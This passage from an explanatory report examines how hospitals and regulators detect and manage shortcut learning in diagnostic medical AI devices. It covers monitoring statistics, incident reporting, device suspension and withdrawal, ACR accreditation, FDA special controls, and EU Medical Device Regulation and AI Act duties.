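A sudden, large failure is easier to detect. Suppose the device's sensitivity on the older scanner falls from 90% to 60%, and the hospital investigates if the device misses at least 4 of any 13 consecutive cases. The hospital would have about an 83% chance of noticing the fall within the first 13 cases, which take about two months to collect. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% with similar reliability takes roughly 70 cases, or ten months. Both times are counted from the start of the fault and assume that staff confirm each diagnosis promptly.

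Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Even if sensitivity stayed at 90%, a check of 13 cases would include at least 4 misses about 3% of the time. With six such checks a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it rises with each additional cue checked. An alarm should lead to an investigation before anyone concludes that the device has failed, unless waiting would put patients at risk.

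The device's own false alarms are much quicker to measure, because healthy patients are common. The older scanner images about 3,900 patients without a collapsed lung each year, so the hospital can collect 138 of them in less than two weeks. False alarms in healthy patients who have the cue can therefore indicate a shortcut long before the hospital has enough missed cases to count.

### Pooling hospitals and choosing which cases to check

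Ten hospitals of the same size, with the same share of older scanners, would together reach 69,000 examinations in about nine weeks. The College runs a registry for this purpose, called Assess-AI. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* says the registry can detect changes caused by new scanners, protocols or patients, and reports that four health systems had it fully running, with dozens more joining.

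Pooling would help smaller hospitals most. *The Wild West of Medicine*, a study of how hospitals govern AI, found that resources and expertise were unequal and that it was unclear who should monitor performance. Its participants recommended more centralised monitoring.

Pooling results across hospitals helps only if the hospitals share the spurious cue. If one hospital has a scanner that no other hospital uses, the others contribute no cases from that scanner, and combining the results may hide the problem. Hospitals also need to use the same device version, threshold and definition of the disease. A registry should report each hospital's results separately as well as the total, since a pooled AUC can be misleadingly high.

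Targeted sampling reduces the work of confirming diagnoses. Over 21 months, the older scanner would take 6,900 images. With sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, the device would clear about 6,100 of them, including 14 that show a collapsed lung. A radiologist who reread a random 1,000 of the cleared images would expect to find only two of those 14. Staff would find more by searching for cleared patients who received a chest drain or had a scan showing a collapsed lung within two days of the image.

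A targeted sample is good for finding errors but can't be used directly to estimate how common they are. For that, the hospital needs either a random sample as well or each patient's probability of selection, which it can use to weight the results. Targeting also doesn't shorten the 21 months, since the number of diseased patients stays the same.

A fixed sampling plan can become outdated when the mix of patients changes. Kore and colleagues imagine a hospital where 90% of patients are men. Each month, it checks 90 alerts for men and 10 for women. If 7 of the men's alerts and 2 of the women's are false, the sample's false-alert rate is 9%. If women later make up 90% of the patients and of the alerts, the true rate rises to about 19%, but the fixed sample still gives 9%. (The paper's own figures, 9.8% and 23%, do not match its counts.) The hospital should therefore compare its sample with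 its current patients before trusting a steady rate.

### How treatment distorts outcome data

Once doctors act on a device's outputs, those outputs affect the outcomes that the hospital uses to judge it. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis, and a device warns about 80 of them early. Doctors give antibiotics, which prevent sepsis in 30 of the 80. The hospital's records then count those 30 warnings as false alarms and show 70 cases of sepsis, 50 of them with warnings, so the device's sensitivity appears to be 71% instead of 80%.

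The opposite error can hide a shortcut. Suppose 20 patients have a collapsed lung but no drain, and the device detects 10 of them. If doctors never diagnose 5 of the other 10, perhaps because the device's result reassured them, the records contain only 15 cases, 10 of them detected. The measured sensitivity is then 67%, although the true sensitivity is 50%. This error is largest in the patients for whom the device works worst, so the gap in sensitivity between patients with and without the cue (here, the drain) appears smaller than it is.

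A similar problem arises when a radiologist sees the device's output before writing a report and software later extracts the diagnosis from that report. The hospital is then partly comparing the device with itself. Kore and colleagues point out that the accuracy of automatic labels can also change when the patients change, which may hide a real fall in the device's performance.

A hospital can reduce these errors by asking radiologists who can't see the device's outputs to read a random sample of images. It can also compare later results with those from the silent trial, when the device had little or no influence on treatment. The independent readings can correct the figures for a visible condition such as a collapsed lung, but they help less with sepsis, because nobody can tell afterwards whether a treated patient would have become ill without treatment.

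### Why incident reports rarely identify a shortcut

Hospitals also learn about errors from the staff who notice them. In August 2026, ECRI, a US patient safety nonprofit, expanded its confidential Problem Reporting Network to cover AI (ECRI, 2026). The network accepts reports of errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI tools used in patient care, according to *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026). ECRI had begun to receive such reports by November. It also has an FDA contract to help develop ways to evaluate devices in use.

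ECRI also surveyed 124 hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety, risk and compliance. In the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said that an error had reached a patient or influenced a decision about care. Another 35% were unsure, but Pennic's article is inconsistent about which question the 35% were answering. The leaders most often encountered programs that draft notes from conversations with patients, so the survey is only indirect evidence about diagnostic devices.

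Shortcuts are hard to detect from incident reports because a report usually describes one patient, and a shortcut is a pattern across many. If a device relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs and misses one in a patient without a drain, the image contains nothing unusual to report. Staff rarely report correct results, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the reports alone. Staff are also unlikely to notice the device's error when they have made the same one.

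Reports can still suggest a cue if they include enough detail. Suppose a hospital receives three reports of missed collapsed lungs, all in patients without a drain, and 20% of its patients with the condition have no drain. If drains made no difference to the errors or to reporting, the probability that all three patients would lack one would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. However, staff are more likely to report a miss in an untreated patient, because a miss in someone who already has a drain seldom causes harm. The three reports justify testing the device on patients with and without drains, but they don't prove that it relies on drains.

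A useful report form would have fields for the device's version, the score, the scanner, any suspected cues and what the clinician did after seeing the output. The hospital should also save the image so that an investigator can run the device on it again.

### Investigation and suspension

Kore and colleagues found no trustworthy automated way to determine what causes drift, so people have to investigate. A sensible order begins with the checks that take the least time:

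1. Confirm that the device received the right type of examination and that nobody changed its version, threshold or settings.
2. Run the saved reference images again. If the scores differ from those at go-live, the device or its software has changed. If they are the same, the cause is more likely to be new images, different patients or unreliable diagnoses.
3. Compare recent patients and images with those in the acceptance test.
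4. Check a sample of the diagnoses, since a change in reporting can look like a change in performance.
5. Measure errors separately for each scanner and suspected cue, then edit or mask images to test any cue that stands out.

Before deployment, the hospital should decide who can stop the device. In a talk covered by Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI chief executive Marcus Schabacker urged health systems to settle who has this authority. The article distinguishes three decisions: overriding one output, suspending the device across a unit, and declaring it safe to use again. An investigation may take weeks, so the person who can suspend the device shouldn't have to wait for the findings.

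Under the College's standard, practices should also choose who may take a device offline. The standard recommends considering specific rules for stopping use in children, such as after a significant fall in performance or a persistently high rate of overrides. A hospital could set similar rules for patients without a cue, for example suspending the device if it misses 4 of 13 consecutive cases and an investigator confirms the misses.

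Hospitals sometimes keep using a device they have doubts about because a clinician reviews every image. Schabacker questioned how much protection this gives, since a hospital can't tell from a reviewer's brief glance at an X-ray how often reviewers catch serious errors. The hospital can measure this by checking how often reviewers corrected the device in cases where later evidence proved it wrong. If they corrected few of its errors, their review is a poor reason to delay suspending the device.

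### Withdrawing a device

Packer, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Off-Boarding in Radiology*, surveyed staff at an NHS trust two months after it withdrew a chest X-ray tool. The tool had flagged suspected lung cancer so that patients could have a CT scan the same day. Forty of 187 staff replied. Of these, 70% agreed that AI benefited patients, compared with 66% to 71% in three earlier surveys.

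The share of surveyed staff who found AI a logistical burden was 52% soon after the tool was introduced, 26% in the last survey before it was withdrawn, and 35% after the withdrawal. Some staff described relief at simpler work, while others regretted a less efficient pathway or the loss of clinical value. Staff also mentioned the emotional strain of dealing with patients the tool had sent for urgent tests.

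The survey can't establish how the withdrawal affected care, because about four in five staff did not reply and only five of the respondents report on X-rays. Two of those five were disappointed, and one had come to rely on the tool. Someone who has relied on a device may need time or support to work safely without it.

Packer and colleagues propose three phases for a withdrawal: an assessment beforehand, a gradual transition, and support afterwards. Their protocol addresses withdrawals caused by sudden changes in funding, contracts or strategy. But a hospital that discovers a dangerous shortcut may have to switch the device off the same day, so before go-live it should plan the return to ordinary reading and make sure enough radiologists will be available.

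After such a withdrawal, the hospital must also look for patients whom the device may have harmed. If the device's sensitivity on the older scanner was 60%, it would have missed about 32 of the 80 collapsed lungs there each year. Radiologists may have caught many of these, so the review should start with patients whom the device cleared and nobody examined again. For a condition that develops quickly, such as a collapsed lung, the review mostly helps explain past harm, but a patient with a missed cancer may still be treatable.

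### The American College of Radiology's accreditation programme

On 1 December 2026 the American College of Radiology launched an accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI. According to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), the programme is the first of its kind in the world and will begin with 10 pilot sites in early 2027. It covers devices regulated by the FDA and some AI tools that are not.

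The programme will assess governance, security and privacy, technical integration, local acceptance testing, staff training and continuous monitoring. Facilities must keep an inventory of the AI tools they use. The underlying standard, which the American College of Radiology's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* summarises, recommends that practices have a governance group that includes a radiologist or similar physician and whose members are impartial about the device under discussion. They should also report regularly on accuracy, drift and subgroup performance, compare their results with a registry such as Assess-AI, and review possible harm to patients.

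AHRA's *ARCH-AI and Assess-AI* explains that an earlier scheme, ARCH-AI, recognises facilities that attest to having such arrangements. The College used this scheme as a precursor to accreditation. Becker's Hospital Review's *American College of Radiology to establish AI accreditation program* reported that the College's council would probably approve accreditation in spring 2027. Independent assessment should be more reliable than a facility's own statement, but the pilot sites have not yet produced results.

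Accreditation could make shortcuts easier to find, because a facility with an inventory, a local test and subgroup reports already has most of the necessary records. However, the standard doesn't list cues such as drains or side markers. A facility could meet the subgroup monitoring requirement with results by age and sex, and never compare patients with and without the cue its device relies on.

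## What the United States requires

Accreditation is voluntary, but a company generally needs the FDA's permission to sell diagnostic AI in the United States. Statutes, regulations and the FDA's special controls for a type of device are binding. Final guidance contains recommendations, and a manufacturer can use a different approach that satisfies the law. Draft guidance and discussion papers are proposals. None of the device classifications described below explicitly requires an audit for shortcuts, though some of the testing they require would expose certain shortcuts.

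Searches for recent documents may need to include "Super Intelligence" as well as "AI", because an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use the new term. The order didn't change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

### Routes to market

US law divides medical devices into three classes. General controls, such as rules on registration, labelling and manufacturing quality, apply to all three. A class II device must usually meet special controls as well, and a class III device needs premarket approval, the most demanding review. Any device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976 starts in class III, whatever its risk, according to a Federal Register order, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026).

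A manufacturer can avoid premarket approval in two ways. It can submit a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), arguing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate and must not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness. When no suitable predicate exists, the manufacturer can submit a De Novo request asking the FDA to place the device in class I or II. If the FDA agrees, that device can serve as the predicate for later ones.

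The FDA has authorized software for reading capsule endoscopies through both routes. In this examination, the patient swallows a small camera that films the gut, and a clinician reviews the video. The FDA granted a De Novo request for the first such software, NaviCam ProScan, in December 2023. An FDA database entry shows that the agency cleared a second product, Deep Capsule, through a 510(k) in March 2026, a year after its manufacturer applied.

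Comparing a device with its predicate can't by itself expose a shortcut, because both may rely on the same cue. The special controls are more useful, since later devices of the same type must meet them too.

### The testing conditions for capsule-endoscopy software

The FDA published its classification of this software as a final order on 30 November 2026, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). The conditions had applied to NaviCam ProScan since 2023. In the corrected order it sent to the manufacturer, the FDA (2024) requires the following:

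- The test data must represent the patients, data sources and image quality that the device is likely to encounter.
- They "must be from sites that are different from sites used in training" or development.
- The manufacturer must report subgroup results "for each study site, relevant demographic sub-groups, and acquisition systems".
- It must measure the performance of the software alone, without a clinician.
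- It must collect data after the device goes on sale, unless the FDA decides that the premarket evidence is sufficient.

The second condition requires an external test, which could show that the device relies on, for example, one hospital's way of preparing patients. The order doesn't require the manufacturer to check for cues that all the hospitals share.

The required comparison of acquisition systems reveals little about this product because it works with only one brand of capsule. For software that accepts images from several brands, the same comparison could reveal that a model relies on recognising the camera.

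Testing the software alone matters because a clinician may correct its errors. If only the combined performance of the software and clinician is available, nobody can tell whether the software relied on a spurious cue and the clinician compensated.

### What the manufacturer submitted

The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for NaviCam ProScan* shows how far the original evidence met these conditions. The manufacturer, Ankon, collected videos from 2,642 patients at eight institutions in China. It trained the lesion detector on 1,476 of them and tested the software alone on another 218 from the same collection.

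| Result for the software alone | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| For each image | 95% | 98% |
| For each patient | 98% | 37% |

The software flagged 56 of the 89 patients without a lesion. Specificity was much lower for patients than for images because a single false alarm in a video was enough to flag the patient. If each normal image had a 2.46% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, only 37% of healthy patients would have no false alarms in 40 images (0.9754⁴⁰). Anyone judging a device that reads many images per patient should therefore ask for results by patient.

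Ankon also submitted a European trial with 133 patients at seven centres. Experienced clinicians read every video without the software, and clinicians at other centres read the videos again with it. A board of experts decided that 105 patients had a significant lesion. Clinicians identified 83 of these patients without the software and 98 with it, and neither group had any false alarms.

These results support using the software alongside an experienced clinician, but the trial didn't record the software's own errors. Ankon had therefore tested the software alone only on patients from the institutions that supplied its training data, and its tests at outside hospitals all involved clinicians. Testing the software alone at other hospitals would be the most likely way to expose a shortcut. The trial's reference diagnoses were another weakness, because the board's five members were among the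 22 clinicians taking part.

The FDA acknowledged these gaps, noting that less experienced clinicians might rely too much on the software and that it couldn't rule out differences between patient populations that the studies had not addressed. It still concluded that the probable benefits outweighed the risks, but required a further study once the device was on sale. That study must compare reading with the software to ordinary reading, and report the software's output before clinicians intervene.

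Under the corrected order, Ankon has 24 months after the FDA approves the study plan to enrol all the patients. The FDA expected to approve it within 60 days, so enrolment could continue until about February 2027, more than three years after the FDA first allowed the device on the market. Ankon must update the label with the results. If it misses the study's deadlines, the FDA can treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, which would make selling it illegal.

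Few AI devices in earlier years had undergone prospective trials, which enrol patients and follow them forward. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined public summaries for 130 devices authorised between 2015 and 2020 and found that 126 had undergone only retrospective studies, which use cases already on file. Evaluation on patient outcomes is rarer still, found for only 3 of the 1,357 devices in a later count that ran to December 2025.

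A retrospective study can still expose a shortcut if the auditor compares patients with and without the cue. Its main weakness is that old records may not show who had the cue, whereas staff in a prospective study can record it as they enrol each patient.

### How the conditions differ between device types

The FDA writes special controls for each type of device, so protection against shortcuts varies. The table compares the capsule order with two others that the FDA published in 2026. One covers software that takes measurements from medical images, such as how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The other, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (Federal Register, 2026), covers software that helps dermatologists assess suspicious skin lesions.

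| | Capsule endoscopy | Measurements from images | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of test data | Sites not used in development | Independent of the training data | Lesions chosen by typical users, such as dermatologists |
| Subgroups | Site, demographic group, acquisition system | Important groups, for example those defined by confounders, other diseases or image acquisition | Age, site on the body, skin type and other clinical factors |
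| Minimum sensitivity | None stated | None stated | 90% for lesions likely to spread, unless the manufacturer can justify less |
| Data after sale | Required unless the FDA waives it | Not among the special controls | Required unless the FDA waives it |

The conditions for measurement software come closest to requiring a shortcut audit. The test data must contain enough cases from important groups, such as patients who differ in "clinically relevant confounders", to estimate the device's performance in each group with confidence intervals. The manufacturer must also describe these groups in the training data and summarise the results by confounder on the label. If the same wording applied to a device that detects collapsed lungs, a reviewer could reasonably ask for separate results for patients with and without a chest drain. However, the order doesn't list specific confounders, so the test's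 usefulness depends on the list that the manufacturer and the FDA draw up.

The conditions for skin devices set a minimum sensitivity of 90%, which is easy to enforce but wouldn't catch a shortcut that causes false alarms. A device with false alarms triggered by scale bars, like the network that Winkler's team tested, could still meet that minimum. The manufacturer must justify the device's specificity, but the order sets no minimum for it and doesn't mention rulers, ink or other objects in the picture. The order does require tests of whether results stay consistent between operators and under "challenging use conditions". Those tests would expose the fault if they included a lesion photographed with and without a scale bar.

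The manufacturer must also show that doctors diagnose lesions more accurately with the device than without it. This requirement is useful because a device that relied heavily on an irrelevant object might mislead doctors. But the study wouldn't reveal that reliance if the object was absent from the study images or if doctors corrected the device's errors.

These skin devices used to need premarket approval. In 2022, most members of an FDA expert panel thought there was too little information to set adequate special controls, and some opposed moving the devices to class II. The FDA moved them anyway, arguing that the special controls it had strengthened after the panel's advice would manage the risks and that easier access would benefit patients. Manufacturers no longer have to submit the annual reports that premarket approval requires, so the post-market study has become more important.

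The panel had also warned that performance might drift. The FDA replied that the two devices already on the market have fixed algorithms, which don't change with use. This answers only part of the concern, because the drain detector in the invented hospital was also fixed, and its sensitivity still halved when doctors began to X-ray patients earlier. The requirement to collect data after sale addresses the rest better, provided the study includes the patients and equipment that have changed.

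### The 2025 draft guidance

The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) discusses shortcuts more directly than the special controls do. It warns that a model can learn features of particular scanners, patient groups or hospitals that have little to do with the disease. One example is a collection of skin images in which all the melanomas were photographed beside a ruler. The draft adds that spurious correlations are particularly hard to find when the test data contain the same confounders as the training data.

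Its recommendations would help with some cues more than others.

| Recommendation | What it could expose | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Use test data from sites that supplied no development data | Reliance on one hospital's equipment or routines | Cues common to most hospitals, such as chest drains |
| Test at several sites, for example three in different parts of the United States | Local cues that one outside hospital happens to share | Equipment or patients absent from all the sites |
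| Report results by disease severity, demographics, equipment and other relevant characteristics | Worse performance in a listed group | Cues that nobody recorded |
| Describe where, when and how the data were collected | Sick and healthy patients drawn from different sources | Habits that staff never wrote down |

The draft also recommends that manufacturers process test data only in ways that match the device's real use, and justify any exclusions. A reviewer who followed this advice would have questioned the Stanford hip fracture test, which left out X-rays with patient details printed on them. If important patient characteristics are missing from the data, the manufacturer should explain why and justify using the data without them. An auditor can use these explanations to list the cues that remain unchecked.

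The draft recommends that applicants using foreign data explain how the patients and medical practice compare with those in the United States, and warns that AI devices may need a higher share of US data than other devices. None of the studies in the NaviCam ProScan summary took place in the United States. Under the draft, a similar application would need a much fuller explanation of why the results should apply to American patients.

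The law firm Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* lists the measures in the draft, including AUC, sensitivity, specificity and predictive values. It also lists repeatability studies and subgroup analyses to check for bias. The subgroup analyses matter most for finding shortcuts.

According to MedTech Dive, the draft recommends a plan to monitor the performance of devices in use, because changes in patients or disease patterns can affect a model. The plan would have to include separate error rates for patients with and without the cue behind a stable shortcut to reveal that shortcut.

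All of this remains advisory. The draft specifies that "should" means recommended, not required, and even a final version would contain only recommendations. The FDA had put the document on its lower-priority list for the 2026 fiscal year. In October 2026 it moved it to the top list for the next 12 months, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Publication still isn't guaranteed, since one of the seven documents to be finalised on that list was left over from the year before. A hospital can already use the draft as a list of questions for a manufacturer, and can make satisfactory answers a condition of purchase.

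### Repairing or updating an authorised device

An audit may lead a manufacturer to retrain a model that is already on sale. Under FDA rules, the manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. Retraining a model to stop relying on chest drains would probably require one, because the purpose is to change which patients the model identifies.

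If the FDA authorises a manufacturer's predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can release changes that follow the plan without a new application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and the performance they must achieve. Plans are generally optional. Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022. Yoo (2025) dates the FDA's final guidance on writing them for AI devices to August 2025, after an earlier version in December 2024.

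The device type for the measurement software discussed above includes a plan, and the special controls set binding conditions for it. The manufacturer must assess the risks of each planned change and document how it will test the result. The label must include a version history, the current performance, and an explanation of how users will learn of changes. A hospital needs this information to know when to rerun its reference images and repeat its acceptance test.

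A plan can speed up a repair, but it can also let a model rely more on a shortcut with each update. Suppose a manufacturer's plan allows it to retrain a pneumothorax detector every six months and release the new version if its AUC on a fixed test set does not fall. If most of the pneumothorax cases in that set have chest drains, a version that relies more on drains could score higher and pass. The plan should therefore also set separate pass criteria for patients with and without a drain.

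The plan also has to cover the repair that the audit shows is needed. If it covers only retraining on new images, the manufacturer may still need a new application to change the network or exclude some patients from the intended use. A hospital therefore can't assume that a plan allows every fault to be repaired quickly.

### Reporting and correcting faults after sale

Manufacturers must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause or contribute to either if they happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days. Under the same regulation, hospitals must report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer, within 10 working days.

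These duties are binding, but they apply only once somebody connects the harm to the device, and a report of a single incident is rarely enough to identify a shortcut. The FDA's contract with ECRI could produce better ways to evaluate devices in use, but it doesn't itself require manufacturers or hospitals to compare errors between patients with and without a cue.

Manufacturers must also keep a quality management system, with procedures for handling complaints and correcting the causes of faults. Since February 2026 the FDA's rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which the agency considers substantially similar to its earlier requirements. If a hospital sends the manufacturer evidence that a device fails on patients without drains, the manufacturer must deal with the complaint under these procedures. The hospital should include the device version, the number of patients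 in each group and, if privacy rules allow, the images.

According to the draft guidance, the FDA generally doesn't assess compliance with its quality rules when it reviews a 510(k), so clearance is weak evidence that the manufacturer investigates complaints well. Before buying a device, a hospital can ask how the manufacturer handled earlier reports of subgroup failures.

### Rules for hospitals and health-record software

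The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, issued two further rules in 2024. One, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, covers hospitals and other providers that receive federal health funding. They must make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

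This duty wouldn't lead a hospital to check whether a model relies on chest drains or scanner signatures. It also applies more clearly to a sepsis score that takes a patient's age as an input than to an X-ray model that might infer race from the image. A hospital that audited only models with listed inputs such as age or race could miss the X-ray model, even if that model's error rates differed between racial groups.

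The other rule, known as HTI-1, required developers of certified health-record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including how the tools were developed and tested. That information can help an auditor identify suspicious inputs, such as a doctor's order for a blood culture in a model meant to predict sepsis. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these disclosure requirements. Hospitals should check which parts of both rules are in force before relying on them. They can also write the same disclosures into their contracts.

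### Generative AI and hospital-built models

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images. The agency asked for comments on how to assess the risks of these devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper imposes no duties, but Taylor reports that draft guidance on the subject is among the FDA's top priorities for the following year.

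For models that use both images and doctors' notes, future guidance could recommend that manufacturers swap the images or notes between patients and report how often the model's answer changes.

Some legal experts question whether the FDA has authority over generative devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and warn of confusion between regulators, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The dispute matters for audits because manufacturers need to know who can demand their test results, and hospitals need to know where to report a pattern of errors.

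Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb has proposed a separate law for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argues that the government should neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts supported the idea in interviews for *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Academic medical centres have the training data, the model and the patients' records, so they can carry out nearly every test in a shortcut audit. Such a law could require them to run these tests and have someone outside the development team check the results.

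## What the European Union, the United Kingdom and other jurisdictions require

A manufacturer with FDA permission still has to meet separate rules in every other market. In the European Union, these are the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, and the AI Act, whose main duties for medical devices start in August 2028. Great Britain has new post-market surveillance rules but no AI-specific device law. Canada and China rely largely on guidance for testing AI devices.

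### The EU's Medical Device Regulation

The Medical Device Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2017/745) sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III by risk. Software that informs a diagnosis is at least class IIa. It belongs in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient, and in class III if that decision could cause death or irreversible damage. Software that detects collapsed lungs would probably be in class IIb or III.

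For a device in class IIa or higher, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation, usually private, that a national authority has authorised to assess devices. The notified body examines the manufacturer's quality system and technical documents, inspects the company at least once a year, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. For classes IIa and IIb, it generally examines the documents for only a sample of the manufacturer's devices, so it may not have seen the test data for the device a hospital is buying. The manufacturer also chooses and pays the notified body, which therefore has the same conflict of interest as any hired auditor.

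The Regulation imposes three duties that matter for shortcuts:

- **Clinical evidence.** The manufacturer must justify how much evidence the device needs, show that it works for its intended purpose, and update the evaluation while the device is on sale. The Regulation doesn't specifically require an external test or results by subgroup.
- **Risk management.** The manufacturer must identify "known and foreseeable hazards", reduce the risks, and revise the analysis as data arrive from use.
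- **Postmarket surveillance.** The manufacturer must have a plan with indicators and threshold values for reassessing the device's benefits and risks. It must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and serious public health threats.

An auditor's best argument comes from the risk management requirements. Researchers have reported the chest drain problem since 2019, so a manufacturer of a pneumothorax detector can hardly call it unforeseeable. A hospital can ask the manufacturer to show where the risk file mentions drains and which test addressed them.

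Surveillance is less useful because its statistical trigger is a significant increase in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents, which manufacturers must report. A stable shortcut produces no such increase, so the surveillance plan would reveal it only if the plan's indicators included the device's sensitivity in patients without the cue.

Some devices in European hospitals have not yet been through this process. Many software products were in class I under the older EU directive, so manufacturers could certify them without a notified body. These products can stay on sale until the end of 2028 if they meet certain conditions, including no significant change in design. A hospital should therefore check which law a device's certificate or declaration refers to.

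### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) treats a medical device as high-risk if it needs assessment by a notified body and either is an AI system or uses one as a safety component. Most diagnostic AI in class IIa or above will qualify. The articles below are the most relevant to shortcut learning.

| Article | Duty | Use in a shortcut audit |
|---|---|---|
| 10, data governance | Record where the data came from; use relevant and "sufficiently representative" data; look for biases that could affect health and reduce them | Supports a search of the training data for cues |
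| 13, information for users | State the device's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups | Could give hospitals separate results for patients without the cue |
| 14, human oversight | Let users understand the device's limits, override it and stop it; make them aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Helps only if users know which patients are at risk |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently | Supports tests at other hospitals and with edited images |
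| 26, duties of users such as hospitals | Monitor the device, suspend it if it may present a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months | Provides records for comparing errors |
| 72, postmarket monitoring | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the device's life | Could include error rates with and without the cue |

Article 10, the most important of these, covers biases likely to affect health and safety as well as those that lead to discrimination. It therefore covers a model that misses collapsed lungs in patients without a drain even if its errors are equally common in every racial group, sex and age band, a case the American rule on discrimination in health care would not cover.

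Requiring representative data does not by itself prevent shortcut learning. A training set that mirrored the invented hospital would contain 80 collapsed lungs with a drain and 20 without, and a model could learn the shortcut from it. Under Article 10, however, the data must be representative for the device's intended purpose. If that purpose is to find untreated collapsed lungs, the relevant patients are the 875 without a drain, 20 of whom have the condition, and the developer would need many more cases like those 20. A manufacturer that describes the device's purpose vaguely as "detecting pneumothorax" could more easily defend the original data.

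The six-month minimum for logs is too short for some audits. In the earlier example of the older scanner, six months of logs would include only about 40 of the 138 collapsed-lung cases needed. If data protection law allows it, hospitals should keep the records they need for subgroup tests for more than six months.

### Whether and when the AI Act will apply to devices

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them to 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

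The delay covers the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the duties in Articles 8 to 27. Article 72 is in a different chapter, but it concerns only high-risk systems, so in practice it can't apply to a device before the classification rules do.

In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out a separate reform of the device rules that would have changed much more. It included moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists product laws. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, but most of the Act doesn't apply to products in Section B. The EU instead builds similar requirements into those products' own laws. After the move, the Commission would have had to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopted further device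 rules, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, rejected this move when they negotiated the Omnibus in May 2026. The adopted text moves only machinery to Section B, so under current law the high-risk duties will apply directly to medical devices.

| Date | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit where product law already gives equivalent protection | Law |
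| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans | Law |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for medical devices | Law |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply | Law |
| No date | Medical devices move to Section B | Proposed in December 2025; left out of the Omnibus |

The wider device reform is still under negotiation and could reopen the question. The European Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that keeps most of the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, as Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reports, but the law won't change until Parliament and the Council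 agree on a text.

Both sides of this dispute have commercial interests. The trade association MedTech Europe considers the reform critical to resolving concerns that the Omnibus left open, including parallel requirements under two laws. The German association TÜV-Verband warned in September 2026 that the reform could remove devices from the AI Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). It represents inspection companies, some of which earn fees as notified bodies.

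The choice of section may matter less than either side implies. Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, says in *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that the move would have transferred the same requirements into device law, and that a single assessment will cover both laws in any case. For shortcuts, the main risk is that a transfer could weaken or delay the duty to look for biases in the data, a duty the Medical Device Regulation doesn't spell out.

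The same risk exists without a transfer, because the Commission can limit how Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the duties on data, accuracy and oversight, apply to devices. It can do this only where product law protects people equally well, and it can't use this power to limit hospitals' duties under Article 26 or manufacturers' monitoring duties under Article 72.

### Older devices, repairs and sensitive data

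A device model on the market before 2 August 2028 can stay there without meeting the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that this covers new copies of the same model as well as those already sold. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include many devices in public hospitals, are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

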